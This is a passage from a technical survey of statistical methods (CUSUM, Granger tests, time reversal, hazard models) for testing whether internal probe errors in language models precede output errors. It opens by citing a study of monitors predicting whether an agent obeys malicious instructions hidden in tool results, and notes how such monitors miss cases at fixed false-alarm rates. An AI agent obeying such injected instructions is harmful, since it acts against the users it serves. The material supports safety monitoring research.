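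Gao used probes to predict whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's result. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at a threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test set. A lead-lag study should therefore report both its target false-alarm rate and the rate measured on test sequences.

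### How fast a detector can react

Even a good detector needs some evidence before it can raise an alarm. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this delay. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the observations follow one distribution, $f_0$, until an unknown time $\theta$ and another, $f_1$, from then on. A detector sees them one at a time and stops at an alarm time $a$, using only what it has seen so far. Two quantities describe it:

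$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[a], \qquad \mathrm{EDD} = \mathbb{E}_\theta[(a-\theta)^+].$$

The average run length to false alarm (ARL) is the mean number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. An ARL of 100 tokens corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The expected detection delay (EDD) is the mean number of observations between the change and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both the ARL and the EDD.

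The standard detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up the evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\Big), \qquad a = \min\{t : W_t \ge b\}.$$

Suppose a probe gives a wrong reading at 10% of tokens while the model's record is right, and at 60% after the record goes wrong. A wrong reading adds $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$ to the running total, and a right one subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81$. With a threshold of $\ln 100 = 4.61$, three wrong readings in a row raise an alarm. If the readings are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, the total goes 1.79, 3.58, 2.77, 4.56, 6.36 and raises an alarm at the fifth token, whereas a rule requiring three consecutive wrong readings would not yet have raised one.

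No detector with a given ARL has the shortest delay for every possible change time, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. In 1971 Lorden therefore considered the worst case over change times and earlier observations. For an ARL of at least $\gamma$, the delay satisfies

$$\mathrm{EDD} \ge \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}\,(1+o(1)), \qquad D(f_1\,\|\,f_0) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\Big[\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\Big].$$

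The divergence $D$ is the average evidence per observation after the change. In the example, $D = 0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.75$, so with an ARL of 100 the bound is about six tokens. The $o(1)$ term vanishes only as $\gamma$ grows, so the bound is approximate at ordinary false-alarm rates. CUSUM also reaches the bound only as $\gamma$ grows.

The formula also shows how equal false-alarm rates can create a false lead. Suppose an internal and an output signal both change at token 50, with divergences of 2 and 0.5. With an ARL of 100, the best possible delays are 2.3 and 9.2 tokens, so the internal signal appears to lead by about 7. With an ARL of 10,000, the delays double and the false lead grows to about 14. A real lead of 20 tokens would add 20 to each, giving 27 and 34. Repeating the analysis at several false-alarm rates can help separate a real lead, which stays constant, from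 a false lead caused by a difference in detectability, which grows with $\ln\gamma$.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM to last-layer hidden states, averaged over sentences, to predict loops in reasoning models. For Phi-4-reasoning, an open model from Microsoft, it reports that the detector caught 74% of loops early, with an average lead of 1,421 tokens. But the detector raised an alarm in 28% of responses without a loop. Its lead is eight times as long as PREWARN's on Apertus, but its false-alarm rate is more than five times as high, and the models and test conditions also differ.

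### The delay in detecting hallucinations

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change detection for monitoring a deployed model over many interactions, for example after an update. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies it within single answers, using 2,700 test answers from RAGTruth. Of these, 943 contain an unsupported passage, and the change time is the first token of the first such passage.

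The detectors read 33 features per token, including text statistics, output log-probabilities and estimates of whether the source supports the text. None of the features are hidden states. Itkin estimated their divergence at 3.5, so for an ARL of 100 tokens the bound is

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}.$$

A different method of estimating the divergence gave 2.8, and a bound of 1.6 tokens. Both figures treat tokens as independent, which is optimistic because some features average over neighboring tokens. The detectors were much slower:

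| Detector, at an ARL of 100 | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

These detectors missed 60% to 76% of onsets, so the delays were measured only on the minority they caught. The recurrent network was the fastest but caught the fewest onsets, and may have caught mainly the easy ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

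Itkin attributes most of the gap between the recurrent network and the bound to the features and the score computed from them. The network's score carried 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, and at that lower rate the same formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. Recalibrating the score helped little. He suggests that features which separate the two states more clearly, such as probes on hidden states, might reduce the delay.

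The study cannot show that alarms come before the onset, because it counts any alarm before the onset as a miss. Some of those alarms could be real early warnings, but many are probably chance crossings. If false alarms were independent and had a 1% chance of occurring at each token, 45% of answers with an onset at token 60 would have at least one before it. The high miss rate is therefore partly due to the high false-alarm rate allowed per token, not only to a weak signal at the onset.

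### Longer warning horizons

A researcher can also seek earlier alarms by training a monitor to predict failures further ahead. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PrefixGuard*, a monitor for agents that work in steps, such as issuing a command and reading the result. For a run of $T$ steps and a warning horizon of $h$, step $t$ is a positive training example if the run fails and $T - t \le h$. With a horizon of 3, only the last few steps of a failed run are positive examples, while an infinite horizon makes every step of a failed run positive.

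Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each horizon and set its threshold for false alarms in 10% of successful runs. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the results were:

| Horizon in steps | Failed runs with an alarm before the end | Mean lead, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 22% |
| 8 | 94% | 32% |
| 18 | 87% | 39% |
| 37 | 81% | 48% |
| infinite | 88% | 62% |

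The false-alarm rate was nearly constant, so the longer lead came with more missed failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long horizon makes the training labels noisier because it marks steps that are still far from the failure. But on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the share of failures caught rose from 51% at the shortest horizon to 66% at the longest.

Precision is hard to compare across horizons because a longer horizon makes even a random alarm more likely to be right. On TerminalBench, 7% of steps fall within three steps of the end of a failed run, but 76% belong to a run that eventually fails.

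Each lead in the table is the number of steps from the alarm to the end of the run, because the labels record only whether the run failed. If an agent makes its decisive mistake at step 5 and stops at step 20, an alarm at step 13 has a lead of seven steps by this measure, even though it came eight steps after the mistake.

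## Granger-type tests of precedence

An onset rule or an alarm reduces each error series to a single position. A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, uses both series in full. It tests whether past internal errors improve a prediction of the output error that already uses past output errors. Past output errors have to be included because errors persist. Suppose the output goes wrong at token 50 and stays wrong, and the probe goes wrong at token 51. The probe's error at token 51 then predicts the output's error at token 52, although the output went wrong first. Once the prediction also uses the output's error at token 51, the probe's error does not improve it.

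If adding past internal errors predicts output errors better than past output errors alone, the internal series "Granger-causes" the output series. The term overstates the result, because better prediction does not guarantee that the internal errors caused the output errors, or even that they came first.

### Two regressions

Let $u_t$ be the internal-error score and $w_t$ the output-error score, both computed once the model has read token $t$. The restricted model predicts the output score from its own last $p$ values and some controls $c_t$. The full model adds the last $p$ internal scores:

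$$\text{restricted:}\quad w_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k w_{t-k} + \gamma^\top c_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

$$\text{full:}\quad w_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k w_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k u_{t-k} + \gamma^\top c_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The controls should include the position in the text and the most recent tokens, because a token that mentions box C can disturb both scores at once. The full model and the matching equation for $u_t$ together form a vector autoregression. If $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances of the restricted and full models' prediction errors, the Granger score is

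$$F_{u\to w} = \ln\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

which is zero when the internal past adds nothing.

For a yes/no output error $o_t$, logistic regression takes the place of the linear model:

$$\log\frac{P(o_t=1)}{P(o_t=0)} = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k o_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k u_{t-k} + \gamma^\top c_t.$$

The test then compares how probable the observed errors are under the models with and without the $b_k$ terms. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019) treats the linear test as the same kind of likelihood comparison. If the output stays wrong after its first error, $o_{t-1}$ predicts $o_t$ almost perfectly, leaving little for the $b_k$ terms to explain. In that case, researchers can keep only the positions up to the first error, which turns the regression into a hazard model.

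A larger model always fits its own training data at least as well, so the fairer comparison is on texts that neither model has seen. The held-out gain over $N$ tokens is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log\frac{P_{\text{full}}(o_t)}{P_{\text{restricted}}(o_t)}.$$

If the full model raises the probability of an error from 1% to 5% and an error follows, the gain at that token is 1.61 nats. If no error follows, the loss is 0.041 nats, so 39 false alarms cancel one success. When both models are well specified, $G$ estimates the transfer entropy, which is the information that the internal state's past gives about the current output error beyond what the output's own past gives. For Gaussian series, transfer entropy is half the Granger score.

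Language-model data usually consist of many short texts. Researchers can pool rows from all of them, as long as each lagged value comes from the same text as the value it predicts. *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding, 2007) pooled 100 simulated series of 50 points each. It is safer to subtract the average score at each position across the training texts than to subtract each text's average, which would let later tokens affect earlier values.

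If the test includes too few output lags, the probe can appear useful only because it carries information about the missing output history. The test also misses long leads if it includes too few internal lags, since detecting a 35-token lead takes at least 35. Replacing individual lags with averages over, say, the last 4, 16 and 64 tokens reduces the number of coefficients. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, chose the number of lags with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every added coefficient. Held-out gain can also be used to choose the number, but anyone who tries many lags and layers has to correct for the search.

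Using lags also assumes a fairly constant delay between an internal error and the output error. In the box story, that delay depends on when the story returns to box C, so the output series should come from side-branch questions.

### Testing the reverse direction

Exchanging $u$ and $w$ gives the test in the other direction, and without it a researcher can infer the wrong order. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined the common view that code reviewers' comments become less careful before their decisions change. It sorted reviews into 50 bins by the reviewer's experience and tested changes from bin to bin, using one to four lags. Changes in the approval rate predicted later changes in the comments' technical specificity at every lag (p ≤ 0.0015). In the expected direction, only the test with two lags was significant (p = 0.036), and a researcher who ran only that test would have wrongly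 concluded that the comments change first.

### A cleaner measurement looks like an earlier one

Even a large gain in one direction and almost none in the other can arise when neither series leads. Suppose a hidden error process $z_t$ has variance 1 and follows

$$z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad u_t = z_t + n_t, \qquad w_t = z_t + m_t.$$

The probe's score $u_t$ and the output's score $w_t$ both reflect the process at the same token, each with its own independent noise. The probe's noise $n_t$ has variance 0.1 and the output's noise $m_t$ has variance 1. With one lag, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) is:

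| Score to predict | From its own last value | Adding the other score's last value |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Probe | 0.669 | 0.675 |

The gain in forecast accuracy comes entirely from the quality of the measurements, although it would usually be read as evidence that the internal error comes before the output error. The best forecast of the output needs a good estimate of $z_{t-1}$, and the probe's last value is a much better estimate than the output's. The full model therefore gives the probe's last value a weight of 0.75 and the output's a weight of 0.075.

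A longer output history helps, because averaging many noisy values gives a better estimate of the hidden process, but it doesn't eliminate the false lead. With unlimited history in both series, adding the probe still raises $R^2$ for the output from 0.28 to 0.38. More data only makes the false lead more statistically significant.

In language models, the output score can be noisier than the probe's reading of the state, which can make the state appear to lead. Researchers train the probe to read the state as accurately as possible, while the output score also depends on wording and answer biases. The probe's reading can also be the noisier of the two. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found strong token-to-token fluctuations in single hidden states and concluded that the state of the computation is spread over the whole context. The models that Tang and colleagues studied work out a box's contents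 only when asked, so a side-branch answer may be less noisy than a probe, and the output would then appear to lead.

Noise can reverse a real lead too. Nalatore and colleagues simulated a series $Y$ that drives another, $X$:

$$X_t = 0.4X_{t-1} + 0.6Y_{t-1} + E_{1,t}, \qquad Y_t = 0.9Y_{t-1} + E_{2,t}.$$

They added a little noise to $X$ and added noise to $Y$ with slightly more variance than $Y$ itself. In the noisy data, $X$ appeared to drive $Y$, while the real influence of $Y$ on $X$ disappeared. They also proved that, in this kind of system, only noise in the driving series can create a false influence in the opposite direction. Noise in either series can hide the real influence. So if internal errors came first but the probe measured them inaccurately, a Granger test could wrongly indicate that output errors came first.

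One easy check is to add noise to the cleaner series. In the example where neither score leads, the correlation between neighboring values is 0.82 for the probe and 0.45 for the output. Adding noise of variance 0.9 to the probe lowers its correlation to 0.45 as well. Each score's past then improves prediction of the other by the same amount, raising $R^2$ from 0.20 to 0.27, and the false lead disappears.

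Nalatore and colleagues instead estimated the noise-free series with a Kalman smoother, which separates a hidden process from measurement noise, and recovered the true direction of influence. But a smoother uses later observations to estimate earlier values, so in lead-lag work it can make an onset appear earlier than it was, as a centered average does. Researchers can avoid this by taking the direction of influence from the fitted model's coefficients rather than running a second test on the smoothed series.

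### Running the series backwards

Another check is to reverse the order of the existing scores within each text, without rerunning the language model, and repeat the test. If one series really leads the other, its lead should shrink or reverse. A false lead caused by noise should stay the same.

The reason is that linear Granger tests depend only on covariances between the scores at different lags. In the example above, the covariance between the output now and the probe $k$ tokens ago is $0.9^k$, and so is the covariance between the probe now and the output $k$ tokens ago. Reversing the order exchanges the two and changes nothing. Now suppose instead that the output reflects the hidden process one token late, so that $w_t = z_{t-1} + m_t$, with the same noise as before. The table gives the net score, $F_{u\to w} - F_{w\to u}$, with one lag:

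| | Original order | Reversed order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, cleaner probe | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Output one token late | 0.37 | −0.004 | 0.38 |

Earlier work had shown that time reversal rejects false influence between mixtures of independent signals. Winkler and colleagues proved that it also gives the right answer when one series influences the other but not the reverse. The proof requires that the two series follow a stable vector autoregression with finitely many lags and no measurement noise, and that their prediction errors at the same time step are uncorrelated. Under these conditions, reversing the time order always lowers the net score.

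The proof compares prediction errors in the two orders. The follower's past does not help predict the driver in the original order, but it can in the reversed order, because the follower's values depend on earlier values of the driver. The driver's prediction error therefore shrinks or stays the same under reversal. Winkler and colleagues show that the determinant of the error covariance matrix is equal in both orders, so the follower's prediction error must grow or stay the same, and the net influence falls.

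The theorem guarantees that the net score falls, but not that it becomes negative. A stricter rule that also requires a negative score can therefore reject real leads, and the one-token lag in the table barely passes it.

The proof does not cover measurement noise. In simulations with such noise, the reversed comparison produced almost no false detections and was slightly less sensitive than the ordinary test. It also worked when the driving series was noisy and the following series was not, where the ordinary test and the net score both failed. The proof also does not cover series that influence each other, as internal and output errors may do once the model's own mistakes enter its context.

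### Autocorrelation and drift

Standard significance tests assume that each observation adds independent information. Neighboring scores resemble each other, so the real amount of information is smaller. For the correlation between two unrelated series of length $T$, the effective number of observations is approximately

$$T_{\text{eff}} \approx 1 + \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{T-1}\frac{T-h}{T}\,r_u(h)\,r_w(h)},$$

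where $r_u(h)$ and $r_w(h)$ are the correlations of each series with itself $h$ tokens earlier. If both follow a process with coefficient 0.9, then 1,000 tokens are worth only about 106 independent ones.

Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* that, with limited data, autocorrelation left over after the regression inflates the results of a Granger test, even though the test includes each output's own past. On brain-imaging data, the chi-squared version of the test gave false positives more than 65% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. In simulations, filtering the series beforehand made the problem worse, with false-positive rates of up to 100%, so smoothing a probe's score adds this risk to the shift in onset described earlier. Removing each series' autocorrelation first did not reliably help.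 They correct the problem by adjusting the test to the effective sample size.

With many texts, a simpler remedy is to resample whole texts or re-pair the two series across texts, as described earlier. Re-pairing tests only whether the series are related, so it does not protect against the measurement-noise problem, in which they are related but neither leads.

The size of the correction for autocorrelation may depend on the probe's layer. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that the similarity between Gemma 2 9B's hidden states $\tau$ tokens apart fell more slowly with $\tau$ in deeper layers. They found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences, and traced much of it to hidden variables that govern long stretches of a sentence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that individual features of hidden states also persist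 longer in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Probes on deep layers may therefore give more autocorrelated scores, and comparing uncorrected p-values would then favor those layers even if they had no greater lead.

The Granger models above and the adjusted test of Cliff and colleagues also assume that the statistics of a series stay constant. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the statistics of language models' hidden states change along a text. The correlation between hidden states a given distance apart depended on their position, and the states varied along more dimensions as the text went on. If both error scores also rise along a text, the probe's last value partly encodes position and will predict the output score for that reason alone. Subtracting the average at each position removes the shared trend but not changes in the relation between the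 scores. Researchers can check for those changes by fitting early and late positions separately.

### Shared causes and the written text

A shared cause can make one series lead another even when neither influences the other. In the example with the one-token lag, the internal score never affects the output score. Both follow the same hidden process, which affects the output score later. Time reversal correctly detects that the internal series comes first, but neither test shows that correcting the internal error would prevent the output error. In the simulations of Winkler and colleagues, time reversal could not rule out a hidden common cause.

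Arai found that brief shocks to both series created a false influence when they reached one series later than the other, but not when they hit both at once. To remove the effect of delayed shocks, he estimates the shock to the source series at each step as the part of its value that its own past does not predict, and adds this estimate as a control. The method assumes that a delayed shock changes the target through the source's last two values, while a real influence works only through the last one. If real influence also lasted two steps, the method could not separate them. It also does not cover a persistent hidden process like the one in the measurement-noise example.

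Much of what causes both internal and output errors in language models is visible in the text, so researchers can control for factors such as the number of objects and recent changes.

When the model writes its own text, an internal error can lead to a wrong word, which becomes part of the input and can affect later outputs. The internal error may still have come first, but a gain in predicting later output errors no longer shows that the hidden state affected those outputs directly. Stopping the analysis at the first output error removes this indirect route. An analysis that continues past that error has to control for the words already written.

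*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple version of this control. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the first reasoning step predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for a probe at the end of the whole reasoning. The control was a classifier that received only the words of the first step, weighted by how distinctive they were. This classifier ignores word order and cannot check the reasoning, so a probe can outperform it simply because the hidden state represents the text better. A second language model given the same text would be a stricter baseline.

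### Two scores from the same token

The probe and the output are often readings of the same column of the network, so their unpredictable parts will usually be correlated at the same token. This breaks a condition of the reversal theorem, and it can leave the direction of influence undefined. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.6:

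$$x_t = 0.7\,x_{t-1} + e_{x,t}, \qquad y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} - 0.12\,x_{t-1} + e_{y,t}.$$

As written, $x$ influences $y$ one step later. But exactly the same statistics arise if $x$ and $y$ influence each other, or if they are mixtures of two sources that never interact. More data cannot determine which description is right unless we know something else about how the process works.

Within a column of a transformer, a middle layer can affect the output, but the output cannot affect the middle layer. Researchers can therefore add the current internal score $u_t$ as a predictor of $w_t$. If earlier internal scores then no longer improve the prediction, a wrong state probably persisted and affected the output at step $t$. If they still improve it, $u_t$ may be missing information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens, or it may just be noisy.

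At the extreme, the two scores are almost copies of each other, as when a last-layer probe reads nearly the same thing as the output. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out what this does to the test. In a linear system with two variables, one lag and influence in one direction,

$$F^{GC} = F^{op}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

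Here $F^{op}$ measures how strongly the target responds to the source, $F^{GC}$ is the proportional increase in prediction error when the regression omits the source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variables. The test detects less than 10% of the response when the correlation is 0.95, and the regression cannot separate the variables when it is 1.

Additional controls can only lower the figure further. In brain-imaging data from 80 regions, it was 39% below the response measure when Cattafesta and colleagues controlled for only the target's past, and 73% below when they also controlled for every other region. A null result from a last-layer probe, or from a regression that also includes probes on neighboring layers, is therefore weak evidence that the internal error has no effect.

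### The result depends on the controls

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) argues that a prompt Granger-causes every token a language model writes in response. Under the general definition, a series Granger-causes a later event if removing the series' history from the available information changes the event's probability. A language model computes each token's probabilities from the text before it, so an informative prompt meets this condition at every step. Bai concludes that a model's apparent reasoning is a form of Granger-causal inference.

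The argument holds for almost any input that affects the output, so it reveals little about any particular one. Its comparison can also overstate how much the prompt helps prediction. Bai compares the model's prediction from the prompt and the text written so far with its prediction from its trained weights alone, although the definition removes only the prompt. If the model has already restated the key facts in its answer, the prompt may add little to the prediction of later text. Bai's formula for directed information, a related measure, does keep the written text in both predictions.

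If a Granger test controls only for the output's own past, it will nearly always find that the internal error Granger-causes the output error. Controlling for everything that can be computed from the text so far is just as uninformative, because the test will then never find this, in any model. Hidden states and output probabilities are both fixed functions of the tokens so far. Anyone who has those tokens and the model's weights can calculate the output probabilities exactly, so no probe reading can improve the prediction.

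A statement that internal errors Granger-cause output errors means very little unless it reports how much the probe improves held-out prediction over named controls, such as the output's own past, the position and a text classifier of stated strength. A gain over these controls shows that the probe provides, in an easily used form, information that they did not capture, though that information may still have been in the text.

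### No direct application so far

No study published up to December 2026 appears to have run a Granger or transfer-entropy test between internal and output errors in a language model. Existing work applies these tests to other time series. For example, *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) measures transfer entropy between units inside a small network over rounds of training, not over tokens.

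Some studies include part of this test. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared a last-layer probe with output measures taken at the same point in a model's reasoning. After eight tokens, next-token entropy and text length together predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.59, while the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.80. This resembles a comparison of restricted and full models, with length as a control. But the output measures included only one measure of uncertainty, at one position and without its history, and the study predicted the correctness of the final answer, not the next output error. It also did not test whether output measures predict later internal states, so the probe's advantage could come from being a cleaner measurement.

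*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) comes closer to the timing a Granger test needs. It probes the hidden state at one position for the entropy of the model's prediction at the next position, and separately for the entropy of the current prediction. A Granger test would check whether the hidden state improves predictions of the next entropy beyond what the current and earlier entropies provide. Even that test would not show whether an internal error came first, because entropy measures uncertainty and a model can be confidently wrong.

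## Hazard models for the position of the first error

A regression that uses only the positions up to the first output error is a hazard model. At each position, it estimates the probability that the first error occurs there, given that the text has had no error so far. It also uses texts that end without an error, which an average of first-error positions must leave out.

### Hazard and survival

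Let $T$ be the position of the first output error. The hazard $h(t)$ and the survival probability $S(t)$ are

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = P(T > t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\big(1-h(j)\big).$$

The first error falls at position $t$ with probability $S(t-1)\,h(t)$. First errors can therefore be rare late in a text even when the hazard there is high, because few texts reach that point without an error.

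Here are ten invented texts of up to four sentences:

| Sentence | Texts still free of errors | First errors | Texts ending here without an error | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

First errors are most common at sentence 2, but the hazard is highest at sentence 4. Half of the texts had an error, but the estimated chance of getting through four sentences without one is 25%, because four of the error-free texts ended before the fourth sentence.

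### One row per position

To fit a hazard model, researchers turn each text into one row per position, up to and including the first error. The outcome $y$ is 1 in the row with the error and 0 in all others. A text with its first error in sentence 3 becomes three rows with outcomes 0, 0 and 1, and a text that ends without an error after two sentences becomes two rows of 0. The ten texts give 24 rows, and $y$ is 1 in five of them.

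The probability of an error at $t$ is $h(t)$ times the product of all earlier $(1-h)$ terms. For a text that ends without an error, only the $(1-h)$ terms remain. If text $i$ has $n_i$ rows, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

$$L = \prod_i \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} h_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,(1-h_{ij})^{1-y_{ij}}.$$

This is also the likelihood of a binary regression on the rows, so ordinary regression software can fit the model. The likelihood does not require errors at different positions to be independent, because each factor is conditional on there being no earlier error. Continuations of the same prompt are still related, so the bootstrap must resample whole prompts here too.

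Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted such a model to 84,540 runs of a 20-step game. At each step, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or wait for a larger one at the end. The event was taking the small reward, and agents that never took it were censored at step 20. The model was

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta^\top x_i,$$

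where $\alpha_t$ gives each step its own baseline and $x_i$ describes the experimental condition. Telling an agent to play a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of stopping by 8.65. If an adult's hazard at some step is 1%, the child's is about 8%.

The left side of this equation is the logit link. The main alternative is the complementary log-log link, $\log(-\log(1-h))$. If a predictor's coefficient is $\ln 2$, a one-unit increase in the predictor doubles the odds of an error under the logit link, but squares the probability of getting through a position without an error under the complementary log-log link. A hazard of 20% then rises to 33% with the logit and 36% with the complementary log-log, while a hazard of 1% rises to about 2% with either. The choice therefore matters little for single tokens, where hazards are usually low, and more for long reasoning steps. The complementary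 log-log link also gives the same coefficient if researchers merge tokens into larger blocks, as long as the predictor is constant within each block.

### When a text ends without an error

A token limit set in advance is the simplest kind of censoring. It stops every text at the same point whether or not an error was about to occur, so the rows before the limit give a fair estimate of the hazard.

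Hazard estimates can be biased when the model's own end-of-text token determines the length of the output. Suppose a model writes shorter answers to questions that are harder for it. Late positions then come mostly from easier questions, so the estimated hazard there is too low for a typical question. If the model writes longer answers to harder questions, the bias goes the other way. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for a fixed amount of output, such as an inventory of 20 boxes, or by adding predictors of both difficulty and length. Supplied text avoids this bias if the writer chose the length without regard to the model's errors.

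Another approach is to treat the ending as a competing outcome, an event that prevents the error from ever occurring. If $T$ is now the position of whichever outcome comes first and $J$ is its type, each type $k$ has its own hazard, and its cumulative incidence $F_k(t)$ is the probability that it has occurred by position $t$:

$$h_k(t) = P(T=t,\, J=k \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\Big(1-\sum_k h_k(j)\Big), \qquad F_k(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} S(j-1)\,h_k(j).$$

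In the ten invented texts, the cumulative incidence of error, which is the chance that an error occurs before the text ends, is 50%. Treating the endings as censoring gives 75%, which estimates the chance of an error if every text ran to four sentences. This estimate is right only if the texts that ended had the same risk of error as those that continued.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) applied competing-risks analysis to 2,787 competition mathematics problems. Ten open models answered each problem ten times. A response could finish with a right answer, finish with a wrong one, or reach the token limit. They treated responses that reached the limit as censored.

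One problem was to find the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one response and the wrong answer 353 after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third, it was still testing primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

In every model, the hazard of finishing with a right answer rose early and then fell. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the two Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, the hazard of a wrong answer eventually exceeded it. The weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models mostly failed by giving wrong answers. Most of the stronger models more often failed by running out of tokens, although Gemma4-31B, the most accurate, rarely did. Dropping unfinished responses would therefore inflate the accuracy of some models more than others. For example, if 50% of responses are right, 10% are wrong and 40% are unfinished, dropping the unfinished ones raises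 accuracy from 50% to 83%.

Jiang and colleagues also fitted a version in which the hazards did not change with the number of tokens already written. On problems not used for fitting, the squared error of its predicted probabilities, averaged over all token budgets, rose from 0.0910 to 0.0939. Removing the information about the problem instead raised it to 0.0973. The number of tokens therefore helped to predict the outcome, but information about the problem helped more.

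These are hazards of finishing a response, not of making the first error in it. In the response that ended with 353, Qwen3-8B had already miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, and rejected 97 as a result. A lead-lag study would place the start of the output error at that miscalculation, whereas the completion time is 3,032 tokens.

### Constant hazard and half-life

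In the simplest hazard model, the risk of a first error, $h$, is the same at every position, so the share of texts with no error in the first $t$ tokens is $S(t) = (1-h)^t$. At the 1% risk per token used earlier, 37% of texts get through 100 tokens without an error, and the half-life, the length that half of texts get through, is about 69 tokens.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to AI agents' success on 170 tasks from the research organization METR. He measured a task's length by how long it takes a human. A constant hazard means that doubling the length squares the probability of success, and that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is

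$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32$$

times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

A falling hazard would produce a lower ratio. A Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, has a falling hazard when $k$ is below 1, and a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.82. Human success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, from about 50% at 1.5 hours to a level still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves only 0.4%.) Ord points out that a mix of people with different abilities would produce such a curve even if each person had a constant hazard, and that a mix of tasks of different difficulty could do the same.

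His data also compare whole tasks of different lengths. They do not record where in a run the first error occurred, so they cannot directly show whether the risk of a first error changes during a run.

### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

Suppose half of all prompts have a hazard of 0.001 per token and half have a hazard of 0.05, and neither ever changes. The texts from hard prompts drop out quickly, so those that remain come increasingly from easy prompts:

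| Tokens completed | Share of surviving texts from hard prompts | Hazard at the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0255 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.0195 |
| 25 | 22% | 0.0119 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.0013 |

The population hazard falls by more than 80% in 50 tokens, although no text became safer as it went on. In continuous time, if $h_i(t)$ is the hazard of text $i$, the average hazard $\bar h$ among surviving texts changes at the rate

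$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[h_i'(t)] - \mathrm{Var}[h_i(t)].$$

If the hazard is constant within each text, the population hazard can only stay level or fall. A rising population hazard therefore means that the hazard increases within at least some texts.

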